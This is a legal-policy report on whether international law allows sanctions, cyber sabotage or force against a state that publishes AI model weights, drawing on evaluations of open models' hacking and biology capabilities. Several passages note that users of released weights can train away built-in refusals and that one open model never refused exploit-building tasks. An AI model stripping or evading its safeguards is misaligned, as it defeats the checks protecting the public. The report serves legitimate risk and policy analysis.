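# International legal grounds for sanctions or force against a state that releases AI weights

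## What is a state's release of AI weights, and why would others want to stop it?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, set during training, that make the model work. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and change how it behaves. Most of the companies with the strongest models keep their weights private and sell access over the internet, so they can still refuse a request, ban a customer or take the model down. Other developers release their weights, which in this report means publishing them so that anyone can download, copy and modify them. A release need not include anything else. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe in *Beyond the Binary* that many developers who call a model "open" hold back the training data and the code.

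Nobody can take back released weights, because copies spread to private machines that neither the developer nor any government can see. A user who has the weights can also train away the refusals the developer built in.

International law becomes relevant when a state publishes a model's weights, or directs or tolerates a firm that does, and other states think the model is dangerous. Those states will want to act before publication, but most legal grounds for coercing another state depend on a wrong or an attack that has already begun.

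### How far open models trail the closed ones

The strongest AI models are closed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models have lagged behind them by an average of four months since January 2026 on its combined index of capability. The difference in score is about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested two open models on 70 short hacking tasks and a set of simulated corporate networks. One of them, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, matched the best closed models of four months earlier on the short tasks. On the networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten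 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. However, the simulated networks have no defenders fighting back, and the institute does not predict that open models will repeat the jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

Other measurements make it less clear that the lag is still shrinking. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agrees with the British figure on hacking but rates the model's overall capability as about equal to that of GPT-5.2, which is six months older. On a test of building exploits for the Chrome browser's engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Mythos Preview scored 57.2. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts a later Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the most advanced closed models on hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary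 Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places Kimi K3, another leading Chinese model, significantly below the newest closed ones. Four to seven months is a fair working range for the lag.

An open model some months behind the best closed ones can still do damage. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Such models are also cheap to run. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the open model did not get as far.

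### What the tests show about danger

Hacking is where the evidence is strongest. Biology is where the fear is greatest, and there the evidence is thinner and harder to read.

The alarm began with written tests. A co-author of the main laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, recalls that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The trial was meant to measure how much of that skill carries over from answering questions to growing a virus.

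Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The tasks together modelled reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants received no protocol, so they had to work out the method themselves and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best chatbots then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The scorers did not know which group had produced each sample.

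The chatbots made no detectable difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI users did better at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also got further through the procedures, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

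This result is less reassuring than it sounds. The team had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. One reason for less concern is that the trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do, so a novice who passed every task would still be some distance from a weapon.

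The trial also used older models. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and gained access to GPT-5 in the sixth week. CAISI estimated that an open model had reached the general level of GPT-5.2 by June 2026, so the closed models in the trial were probably weaker overall than what anyone can now download, though overall capability is a loose guide to capability in biology. The companies had also switched off their safety classifiers, which screen dangerous requests, so the trial was closer to a test of open models than it would have been with ordinary chatbots. No comparable trial with 2026 models has appeared.

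A newer analysis of the same trial by SecureBio and RAND examined the participants' chat transcripts and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Hong and colleagues had seen something similar in the cloning task, where models frequently produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. How quickly the results could change depends partly on why the novices failed. A better chatbot might help a good deal if wrong advice was part of the reason, but it would help little if they failed only because they lacked hands-on skill.

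Refusals offer no protection once a model's weights are released, and they are inconsistent even before that. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused on ten exploit-building tasks, and that it answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though the biology test did not measure accuracy. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, reports that the company's researchers trained their own open model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. The resulting model still fell short of o3, which OpenAI rated below its own "High" level of biological risk. That is reassuring about gpt-oss, but a year later it offers little reassurance about other models.

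There is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. AI models have designed new viruses, but the ones described in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) infect bacteria, not people. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled attack as a credible concern. Özcan and colleagues add that the absence of catastrophe so far does not prove safety, and that waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake. They may be right, but a government that wanted to stop a release today would be acting on a forecast, and it would have to persuade other governments to believe it.

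### Why stop a release, and why not

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a case for nonproliferation that applies to the release of weights. All states share an interest in keeping the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists, and freely available weights make that harder. The paper's best-known argument, that rival powers will use cyberattacks on training runs or even strikes on datacentres to sabotage any AI project that threatens to give one state dominance, fits a release badly. Publishing the weights gives the model to everyone, including rivals, and once copies are everywhere, destroying datacentres would no longer help.

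The publishing state can point to the benefits of open models. They can run privately, with no data going back to the developer, and users can adapt them and keep them after the developer stops supporting them. UK AISI recognises these benefits, along with safety research that needs access to the weights. Governments also lack an agreed test for when a model is too dangerous to publish. And if other developers will release something comparable within months, blocking one release only delays access by that long. The delay may be very valuable, since defenders can use it to patch systems or strengthen disease surveillance, but it achieves much less than prevention and will justify less severe measures.

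### State R, State A and State B

One hypothetical case helps compare the legal grounds. On day 0, State R announces that it will publish the weights of a new model. R's own wet-lab trial clearly shows that the model helps novices make a pathogen. R publishes the weights on day 30, and within hours there are copies on servers in many countries. On day 90, a small group with no tie to R's government uses a copy to make the pathogen and causes an outbreak that harms State A. State B is not specially affected but may want to join A's response.

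The case comes in three variants:

1. A government laboratory in R publishes the weights.
2. R's government directs a private firm to publish them.
3. A private firm makes the announcement and publishes, and R's government, which has seen the test results, merely allows it.

The difference matters because a state answers for its own laboratories far more readily than for its companies.

Before the release on Day 30, A can still prevent it, but nobody has suffered any harm and R may not have broken any rule. After the release, neither sanctions nor force can bring the weights back. A can then punish R, try to deter the next release, or press R to take steps that still help, such as taking down the official download page or handing its test data to A's health authorities.

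The example makes A's case easier than it would be in reality. It assumes that the model is dangerous and that R knew this, whereas a real A would be arguing from disputed benchmarks. It also assumes that the group used R's model, which investigators might struggle to prove because a model running on a private machine sends no records to its developer. Even with these assumptions, R could argue that the group would have succeeded without the model, since five people in the real trial completed the core sequence using only the internet.

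### The law in outline

International law has no legislature or police force. States make it mainly through treaties, which bind the states that join them, and custom, which is general practice that states follow because they accept it as law. Custom binds nearly all states, whether or not they have signed a treaty. Where neither restricts a state, the traditional starting point is that it may act as it likes. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice, forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, held that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. Lawyers disagree about how much of this principle survives, but A still needs either a rule that R broke or a legal ground that does not require a breach.

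The rules on force are stricter. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force between states, with two accepted exceptions. A state may defend itself, alone or with allies, if an armed attack occurs (Article 51), and the Security Council may authorise force under Chapter VII once it has found a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto such a decision. A state can also consent to foreign force on its own territory, though R is unlikely to consent when others want to use force.

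For measures short of force, the main text is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them widely and regard much of their content as customary international law. Under the Articles, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. It must then stop and make full reparation. The injured state is the one to which the obligation was owed, or which the breach specially affects. That would be A, provided R owed A an obligation. The Articles also set out when a state may excuse its own breach, either as a countermeasure against another state's earlier wrong or as a matter of necessity. Unfriendly acts that break no obligation, such as a visa ban, need no excuse.

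No court automatically has jurisdiction over these disputes. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction by special agreement, treaty clause or standing declaration, and fewer than half of the UN's members have such a declaration in force. So each state first judges its own case, at its own risk. If A freezes R's assets over a breach that a tribunal later finds R never committed, A becomes the wrongdoer. Winning in court may not resolve the dispute either. In 1986 the court held that the United States had used force unlawfully against Nicaragua. By then the United States had withdrawn from the case and ended its standing declaration, and that October it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

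## Which forms of pressure need no special legal ground?

State A needs a legal excuse only if it breaches an obligation, so for each form of pressure it has to check what it has promised R or anyone else. The same measure can be a breach against one state but not another. For example, a ban on R's goods breaks a rule if both states belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), but may break none if R is not a member.

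### Unfriendly but lawful acts

Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaches no international obligation. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, gives breaking off diplomatic relations as an example. Dias notes that governments rarely say whether a step is retorsion or a countermeasure, and outsiders often struggle to tell.

A can lawfully protest, expel R's diplomats without giving reasons, refuse visas to R's AI researchers, pull out of joint laboratories and end aid, among other things. It does not have to prove that the model is dangerous or that R did anything wrong. It also does not have to warn R or respond proportionately, and it can start on Day 0, a month before the release. State B can do the same even if the outbreak never reaches it.

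A measure is not retorsion if it breaks a commitment the state has made. For example, the United States, as host to the UN, has agreed to admit delegates it would rather keep out, and an aid agreement may commit the donor to pay. A company in A can turn down customers from R, subject to its contracts, but a government order that forbids every company to sell goods to R is an export restriction, which WTO rules limit.

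The main authority for this freedom is the *Nicaragua* judgment. The United States had ended economic aid to Nicaragua in 1981, later cut its sugar quota by 90%, and banned trade altogether in May 1985. Nicaragua conceded that some of these steps were lawful individually, but argued that together they violated the customary rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another on matters the other may decide freely. The ICJ (1986) was "unable to regard such action on the economic plane" as a breach of that rule. It added that a state need not continue trade longer than it sees fit unless a treaty or other specific legal obligation requires it.

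The United States and Nicaragua had promised each other freedom of commerce in a 1956 treaty, which either could leave only on a year's notice. The United States gave notice and imposed the embargo on the same day, so the embargo broke the treaty, though the sugar cut and the end of aid did not. The treaty allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests, but the court decided for itself what was necessary. It found no evidence that Nicaragua's policies had become a threat in May 1985, since Washington had already been criticising them for four years. It also held that a measure must be necessary when a state takes it. On that reasoning, an embargo that A imposed on Day 10 could not be justified by the outbreak on Day 90.

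The court's brief remark about intervention covered only the action "here complained of". The embargo came from one country, so Nicaragua could still trade with everyone else. The court has not yet had to decide whether the same conclusion applies to sanctions that cut a country off from the main payment systems and punish outsiders who deal with it.

### Tariffs, embargoes and the security exception

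Most states, however, are bound by the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main agreement on goods. It requires members to keep to agreed tariff ceilings, to treat fellow members alike and, with some exceptions, not to ban imports or exports. A punitive tariff on R's goods alone, or an embargo, would normally break these rules.

A would then turn to Article XXI, the security exception, which lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" (reprinted in Weiler, Arato and colleagues, *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, 2025). The action must also concern nuclear materials, concern arms or goods meant to supply a military establishment, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". A separate clause covers action that a member takes to meet its obligations under the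 UN Charter. The WTO agreements on services and intellectual property contain nearly identical exceptions.

The ICJ pointed out that the 1956 treaty between the United States and Nicaragua lacks the words "which it considers". The dispute over Article XXI of the GATT, which does contain those words, is about how much they let a state decide for itself.

No panel (the WTO's equivalent of a trial court) had ruled on the question until Ukraine brought a case against Russia. From January 2016 Russia had stopped Ukrainian lorries and trains bound for Kazakhstan from crossing the shared border. They had to enter through Belarus, with seals and registration cards, and Russia banned some goods from transit. Russia offered no defence on the trade rules and argued that Article XXI left everything to its own judgment, so the panel had no power to review the matter further. Ukraine answered that this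 would let the accused state decide the outcome of its own case. The European Union, a third party, proposed a middle reading in which "which it considers" applies to whether a measure is necessary, while a panel checks for itself whether an emergency exists.

The panel's 2019 report came out close to the European reading, and then Russia won anyway. As Mayer Brown's *WTO Issues Ruling in Russia* (2019) explains, the panel held that it could review the claim and found that Russia had shown an emergency. Its test runs in three steps:

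1. The panel decides objectively whether there is a war or other emergency. An emergency means armed conflict, latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic differences are not enough by themselves.
2. The state defines its own essential security interests, in good faith. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more precisely it has to explain them.
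3. The measure must not be so remote from the emergency that nobody could plausibly think it necessary.

Only the first step is demanding, and for a while it was unclear how demanding. *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, suggested that American steel tariffs might pass this step, while conceding that this could be a minority view. In December 2022, panels rejected the United States' argument that worldwide overcapacity in steel and aluminium was an emergency in international relations.

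Later that month another panel ruled on an American order that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China". In its opening statement, *United States – Origin Marking Requirement* (2021), the US Trade Representative's office had argued that the exception is self-judging and that no panel can find its use unlawful. According to the conclusions the WTO (2022) published, however, the panel found that it may review whether the situation fits one of the listed groups, and that the United States had not shown an emergency. The panel accepted that the United States and others were highly concerned about human rights in Hong Kong but, as The Star's *WTO rules for Hong Kong in its trade dispute with US* (2022) reports, held that matters had not reached a "threshold of requisite gravity".

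### Is a weight release an "emergency in international relations"?

On Day 0 there is probably no emergency in international relations, as Article XXI requires. A and R disagree about whether a model is safe to publish, and a bitter disagreement over Hong Kong fell short of such an emergency. A can reasonably reply that R's own trial shows novices making a pathogen, that publication cannot be undone, and that a government should not have to wait for an outbreak. But those points concern danger, not relations between the two states. A could point to the tension between the two governments, though a panel might well be sceptical if A had caused most of it by recalling its ambassador and threatening sanctions.

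By Day 90, A has a much better case. People are dying, neighbours are closing their borders and A is accusing R in public. R could still argue that private criminals caused a health emergency and that relations between states are a separate matter. A panel would probably side with A, since a crisis of that size almost inevitably affects relations between states.

A would still need to connect the measure to the emergency, which is harder because no embargo can bring the weights back. A ban on selling AI chips to R makes the next model harder to train, so the connection is easy to explain. A tariff on R's wine looks like punishment. The plausibility test is lenient enough that A might defend even the wine tariff as pressure on R to hand over its test data, but A would have to state that purpose and sincerely hold it.

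Other GATT exceptions are narrower. If R's military runs the laboratory, A can ban chip sales under the clause on supplying a military establishment, even without an emergency. Another exception covers measures necessary to protect human life or health, but panels judge necessity for themselves, and an embargo on unrelated goods would be hard to justify.

A would run little risk of a binding WTO ruling against it. The losing side in a panel case can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since the end of 2019 because the United States blocks new appointments. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reported the hundredth refusal in September 2026. The United States appealed the 2022 rulings to this body, which left them without binding force. According to EIN Presswire's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*,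 it did the same in 2026 with a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits. Some members, including the EU and China, have agreed on a substitute appeal process among themselves. Between other members, a state that breaks the rules mostly faces retaliation, which R could impose without waiting for a panel.

### Frozen reserves, suspended treaties and firms in third countries

Freezing the reserves that R's central bank keeps in A is a much heavier measure, which Western governments took against Russia in 2022. It may breach state immunity, the customary rule that shields a state's property from another state's authority. Central bank property has especially strong protection from seizure by courts, but lawyers disagree about whether immunity also covers a freeze by government order. If it doesn't, a freeze may be mere retorsion, unless it breaches an investment treaty or a loan agreement. A cautious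 A would assume that it needs a special legal ground. Freezing the assets of R's officials or companies does not usually raise questions of immunity, but it can breach investment treaties and the owners' human rights.

A can leave a treaty on the treaty's own terms, which requires no justification but takes time. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, A can also suspend a treaty at once if R has materially breached it. That helps only if the treaty covers the release. A cannot suspend an aviation agreement on this ground because R published a model, and would have to defend the suspension as a countermeasure.

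After Day 30, the people A most wants to influence may be outside R. A hosting company in a third state, C, that stores a copy of the weights can remove it more easily than R's government can. A could threaten to cut that company off from A's banks unless it takes the copy down. This is a secondary sanction, a penalty on outsiders for dealing with the target.

The legality of pressure on a company in C depends on how A applies it. A is largely free to decide who may use its own banks and markets, so closing them to the company may breach only A's trade commitments to C. But to fine or prosecute the company for what it did in C, A needs a recognised link to that conduct, such as the nationality of the person responsible or effects on A's own territory or security. A could argue that a downloadable pathogen assistant threatens its security wherever it is hosted, which is a stronger link than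 most secondary sanctions have. Few governments would accept that argument against a company that merely trades with R.

C may also resist. An EU law forbids EU companies to obey certain American sanctions on countries such as Cuba and Iran. Even so, the practice is spreading to trade. TPM Consultants' *October 2026* (2026) describes an American act of September 2026 that allows tariffs of up to 100% on goods from countries that buy Russian oil or gas, which might include India and China. Such tariffs are harder to justify under Article XXI because the emergency is with one state and the measure falls on another. The text does not rule this out, but the sanctioning state has to explain how a tariff on C's exports protects it from R.

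### The objection to unilateral sanctions

Most UN members object to such sanctions in principle. Year after year the General Assembly adopts resolutions against "unilateral coercive measures", which roughly means sanctions that the Security Council has not ordered. More than a hundred states vote in favour, most of them in Africa, Asia and Latin America, while the United States, the EU's members and their allies vote against. The majority argues that these sanctions violate sovereignty and the rule against intervention, that they deprive ordinary people of food and medicine, and that collective coercion is the Council's responsibility. It can cite the Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations, which says that no state may use economic measures to force another to give up the exercise of its sovereign rights.

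The sanctioning states reply that no state has a duty to trade with another, that they aim their sanctions at those responsible and exempt food and medicine, and that Assembly resolutions are not binding. Their legal position is the stronger one for now. In 1986 the ICJ used the same 1970 declaration as evidence of customary law, but still did not find that the embargo on Nicaragua was an unlawful intervention. A large majority does not create custom by itself, because custom also requires general practice, and some of the objecting states impose trade restrictions of their own. Russia, which votes with the majority, defended its restrictions on Ukrainian transit as a matter for its sole discretion.

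But the objection is strongest in cases like R's, because if no rule forbids the release, publishing is R's free choice, and sanctions to reverse it fit the majority's description well.

### Sabotaging a laboratory or a server

Suppose A's hackers get into R's laboratory on Day 20. They could copy the weights to test the model themselves, corrupt or delete the weights, or damage the machines.

Of these forms of pressure, damaging a state's computer systems comes closest to force. Lawyers generally treat a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects match those of a physical attack, and one that wrecked a datacentre's cooling and burned out its processors could qualify. The nearest precedent is Stuxnet, the malicious program that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, note in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber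 Studies Big Data Volume* that many lawyers call Stuxnet a use of force but that no state has formally said so. They think that poisoning a rival's training data would rarely reach that level. France, however, has said that an operation with no physical effects might still count as force.

Below that line two rules remain, sovereignty and non-intervention, and states disagree sharply about the first. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, sorts them into three camps:

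- France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access to systems on another state's territory is a violation, whatever its effects.
- Most Western states, and the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study hosted by a NATO-accredited centre, require physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions.
- Britain does not accept that sovereignty is yet a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States avoids committing itself.

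Kurosaki attributes the split to national interests. A strict rule protects a state from foreign hackers but also restrains its own hackers, so countries that are mostly targets favor one and countries with strong intelligence services want more freedom to act. He is concerned with foreign theft from Western AI laboratories, but the same rules would protect R's laboratory from A.

So if A only copies the weights, France and the African Union see a breach. Under the Tallinn approach there is none because R's system still works, and Britain sees none because nobody has forced R to do anything. Deleting the weights is harder to classify because it leaves the computers intact but removes the model. It is unclear whether that is a loss of functionality, particularly if R has a backup.

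Sabotage that doesn't violate sovereignty may still violate the rule against intervention. Corn and Jensen write that whether corrupting data amounts to coercion depends on the intended outcome, and conclude that carefully designed sabotage of China's AI development might not break the rule. They have in mind an operation that slows a competitor down, whereas an operation to stop a release is meant to take the decision away from R. Unless R already has a duty not to publish, A's sabotage looks like intervention even on the British view. Non-intervention therefore seems a firmer basis than sovereignty for calling the sabotage unlawful.

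Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the strict French and African position, partly because states now regard model weights as national security assets. The African Union's 55 members lend this view some support, but many governments still break into each other's networks. Kurosaki responds by citing the *Nicaragua* judgment, in which the court held that a state that breaks a rule while denying the conduct does not weaken the rule. This is a fair response, but it does less to show that a strict rule exists in the first place, since states may deny hacking for reasons other than law.

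After Day 30, sabotage becomes harder to justify legally and less useful. To delete the copies, A would have to break into servers in many countries, including some that opposed the release, and justify the intrusion to each country separately. Most copies on private machines would survive anyway.

### Force

Missile strikes on R's datacentres, a naval blockade and arming R's opposition all need a legal ground because they fall under the ban on force in Article 2(4), as does a threat of unlawful force. The ban does not cover economic pressure. Brazil proposed extending it to economic measures at the UN's founding conference in 1945, but the other states rejected the idea. An embargo therefore becomes force only when A's navy starts stopping other states' ships.

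Giving money to R's dissidents may be an unlawful intervention without being a use of force. In *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, according to the court's own summary, arming and training the contra rebels was a use of force but funding them was not. The funding still counted towards an unlawful intervention because the rebels aimed to overthrow their government.

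| Measure by State A | Duty at stake | Does A need a ground? |
|---|---|---|
| Protest, expulsion of diplomats, visa bans | Usually none; host-state and free-movement treaties are exceptions | No |
| Ending aid or joint research | Any binding agreement to continue | Only if such an agreement exists |
| Punitive tariff, import or export ban | GATT and other trade treaties | Yes between WTO members, usually Article XXI; no if no treaty applies |
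| Leaving a treaty on its own terms | Notice period | No, once the notice has run |
| Suspending a treaty at once | Duty to perform the treaty | Yes |
| Freezing central bank reserves | State immunity | Disputed; safer to assume yes |
| Closing A's banks or markets to third-country firms | Trade commitments to the firms' home state | Only if such a commitment covers it |
| Fining third-country firms for conduct abroad | Limits on jurisdiction | Yes, a recognised link to A |
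| Hacking in to copy the weights | Sovereignty | Yes for France and the African Union; no for most Western states |
| Hacking in to delete the weights before release | Sovereignty, non-intervention | Probably yes |
| Hacking that destroys equipment | Ban on force, sovereignty | Yes |
| Air strike, blockade, arming rebels | Ban on force | Yes: consent, the Security Council or self-defence |

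## Does releasing weights break any existing rule?

No treaty mentions the release of AI weights, and no customary rule on it has formed, so A has to show that R's conduct breaches a rule made for another purpose. If no such rule applies, A is left with retorsion, the trade exceptions and the few grounds that do not require a breach.

Under the International Law Commission's articles on *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), A must first attribute the release to R and then identify an obligation that the release broke. A's best claim rests on the duty to prevent serious harm to other states, and that claim is much stronger after the outbreak than before.

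### When a release is the state's own act

Attribution is easy in variant 1, where a government laboratory publishes the weights. Article 4 makes a state responsible for the conduct of all its organs, whatever their function and whether they belong to the central government or a province. Under Article 7, the state is responsible even when officials disobey orders, as long as they act in an official capacity. In the *Caire* case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French citizen, took him to a barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because the men had acted under cover of their rank and used the means it gave them. So R would probably be responsible if an employee posted the weights from the laboratory's official account against instructions. An employee who stole a copy and posted it from home would be acting privately.

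In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin argues that a state can also incur responsibility while it is still developing or buying an AI system, if it fails to make the system comply with the state's international obligations. She adds that many of her arguments apply outside the military. But this argument only affects when responsibility can arise, and A still needs an obligation that limits what R's model may do.

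In variant 2, R directs a private firm to publish. Under Article 8, a private firm's conduct counts as the state's if it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. An order to publish this model would be enough. Without an order, A would have to prove control, which is hard. In the *Nicaragua* case, the ICJ held that US support for the contra rebels did not make the United States responsible for their abuses without proof that it had "effective control" of the operations in which they committed them. The court kept that test in 2007, when it ruled on Bosnia's claim that Serbia was responsible for the Srebrenica genocide, and rejected the looser test of "overall control" that a UN war crimes tribunal had used.

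Under this standard, a subsidy, a shareholding or a national strategy favouring open models would not make a firm's release an act of R. A would need evidence that R's officials decided on this particular release, and R would hold most of that evidence.

Variant 3 is the hardest for A, because a state is not responsible for private conduct just by allowing it. Under Article 11, however, a state is responsible for conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own. The ICJ applied this idea to the 1979 seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. It held that the militants' continuing occupation became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini had endorsed it and made holding the hostages state policy, though the initial attack was not Iran's act. A minister in R who praises the firm's "contribution to science" has not gone that far. R would come closer if it took over the download page and declared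 that the model would stay online as a matter of national policy.

Otherwise A has to complain that R failed to stop the firm, which is wrongful only if R had a duty to stop it. In *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021) explains that lawyers usually locate such duties in the particular rules that bind states, and that the Articles contain no general provision on due diligence. He proposes making due diligence part of the general law of responsibility, which could make states answer for private actors more often, but he presents this as how the law should develop.

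The outbreak is not attributable to R in any of the variants, because the group has no tie to R's government. A can attribute to R only the release or the failure to prevent it.

### Public bodies already publish weights

Variant 1 has real counterparts. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government, has published its Falcon models since 2023. Abu Dhabi is an emirate of the United Arab Emirates, and Article 4 covers regional governments, so the UAE would answer for the institute's conduct if the institute is an organ of the emirate. In September 2025, Switzerland's two federal technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released the Apertus models with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre.

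Apertus shows that attribution can be in doubt even when public universities release a model. Swiss law gives the two universities legal personality and considerable autonomy. If they are still organs of the state, Switzerland is responsible for everything they do in that capacity. If they are separate bodies, Article 5 applies, and Switzerland is responsible only when they exercise governmental authority granted by law. Publishing a language model looks more like research than an exercise of governmental authority.

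No government appears to have protested these releases, or any other foreign release of weights, as a breach of international law. In early 2025 Italy's data protection authority acted against the Chinese company DeepSeek over Italians' personal data, and several governments banned its app from official devices, but those measures concerned its chatbot service, not its release of weights. CAISI has described risks in Chinese open models without alleging a legal wrong. The American export rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Commerce Department abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

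This silence does not prove that every release is lawful. Nobody has claimed that Falcon or Apertus can do what R's model does, and a state that says nothing about a harmless model keeps its right to object to a dangerous one. But A would be the first state to claim that a release is unlawful, and it would have no earlier protests to cite as evidence of a custom.

### The weapons treaties

In R's trial, the model helped novices make a pathogen, so A would naturally look first at the treaties on weapons of mass destruction. The three main treaties all forbid assistance, but they differ on which states they bind and whom those states must not assist.

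| Provision | States bound | Whom they must not assist | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article III | All parties | States, groups of states and international organisations | Making or acquiring biological weapons |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article I(1)(d) | All parties | Anyone | Any activity the convention forbids to its parties |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Article I | The five recognised nuclear-weapon states | Any non-nuclear-weapon state | Making or acquiring nuclear weapons |

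The Biological Weapons Convention covers the relevant weapons, but A would have difficulty applying Article III to released weights. The article forbids parties to transfer biological agents, weapons and related equipment to "any recipient whatsoever", but weights are none of these things. It also forbids them to assist others in making or acquiring such weapons, which could include sharing know-how, but this ban mentions only assistance to states, groups of states and international organisations, not to terrorist cells.

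A has a good reply in the parties' declaration, made at their review conferences, that Article III covers any recipient at the international, national or subnational level. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a later agreement among the parties about a treaty's meaning counts in interpreting it. R could answer that the declaration was meant for transfers of material and did not change the separate wording on assistance. If the group worked in R, A could also cite Article IV, which requires each party to prevent the production of biological weapons on its own territory, and Security Council resolution 1540 on weapons and non-state actors, though neither the article nor the resolution mentions publishing information.

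The Chemical Weapons Convention bans assisting "anyone", which includes terrorists. But it covers chemical weapons, including toxins such as ricin, and not viruses. A model that is good at virology may also be good at chemistry, but A would need separate evidence of that. The NPT is the least useful of the treaties, because Article I binds R only if R is one of the five recognised nuclear powers, and even then it covers only assistance to states.

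The harder question is whether publishing a general-purpose model worldwide counts as assisting anyone. None of the three treaties defines "assist". On a narrow reading, R assists only if it wants the weapon to exist. A looser reading would also cover R if it knew that a particular recipient was making one. But A would need a reading broad enough to cover a government that knows only that someone, among perhaps millions of users, may misuse the model.

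Comparable rules support the narrower readings. Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility makes a state responsible for helping another state commit a wrong only if it knows the circumstances of that wrong, and the International Law Commission understood the article to require an intention to help. In the Bosnian case, the ICJ held that complicity in genocide requires at least knowledge of the perpetrator's genocidal intent. The 1997 treaty banning landmines has an assistance clause much like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. When Australia ratified the landmine treaty, it declared that "assist" meant actual and direct physical participation. That declaration concerned joint military operations and binds no other state, but it shows that some governments read the word narrowly.

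The treaties' protection of science also favours R. In the Biological Weapons Convention, states promise the fullest possible exchange of scientific information for peaceful purposes, and the other two treaties have similar clauses. Governments have published alarming information before. In 2005 scientists at two American government institutions, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, helped publish the complete genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus and an account of how they had rebuilt it. Many scientists criticised the decision, but no state seems to have called it a breach of Article III.

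A can point out that the influenza papers were useful mainly to experts, whereas R's own trial shows that its model helps people with no training. A release looks more like handing out instructions the more specifically the model was built to design pathogens and the more clearly R knew the result. A government laboratory that trained a model specially for that purpose and then published it would have trouble relying on the treaties' support for science. If R's model is an ordinary chatbot that is also good at virology, most lawyers would probably say that releasing it is not assistance under these treaties. A would then have to rely on the general duty not to harm other states.

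### The duty to prevent harm across borders

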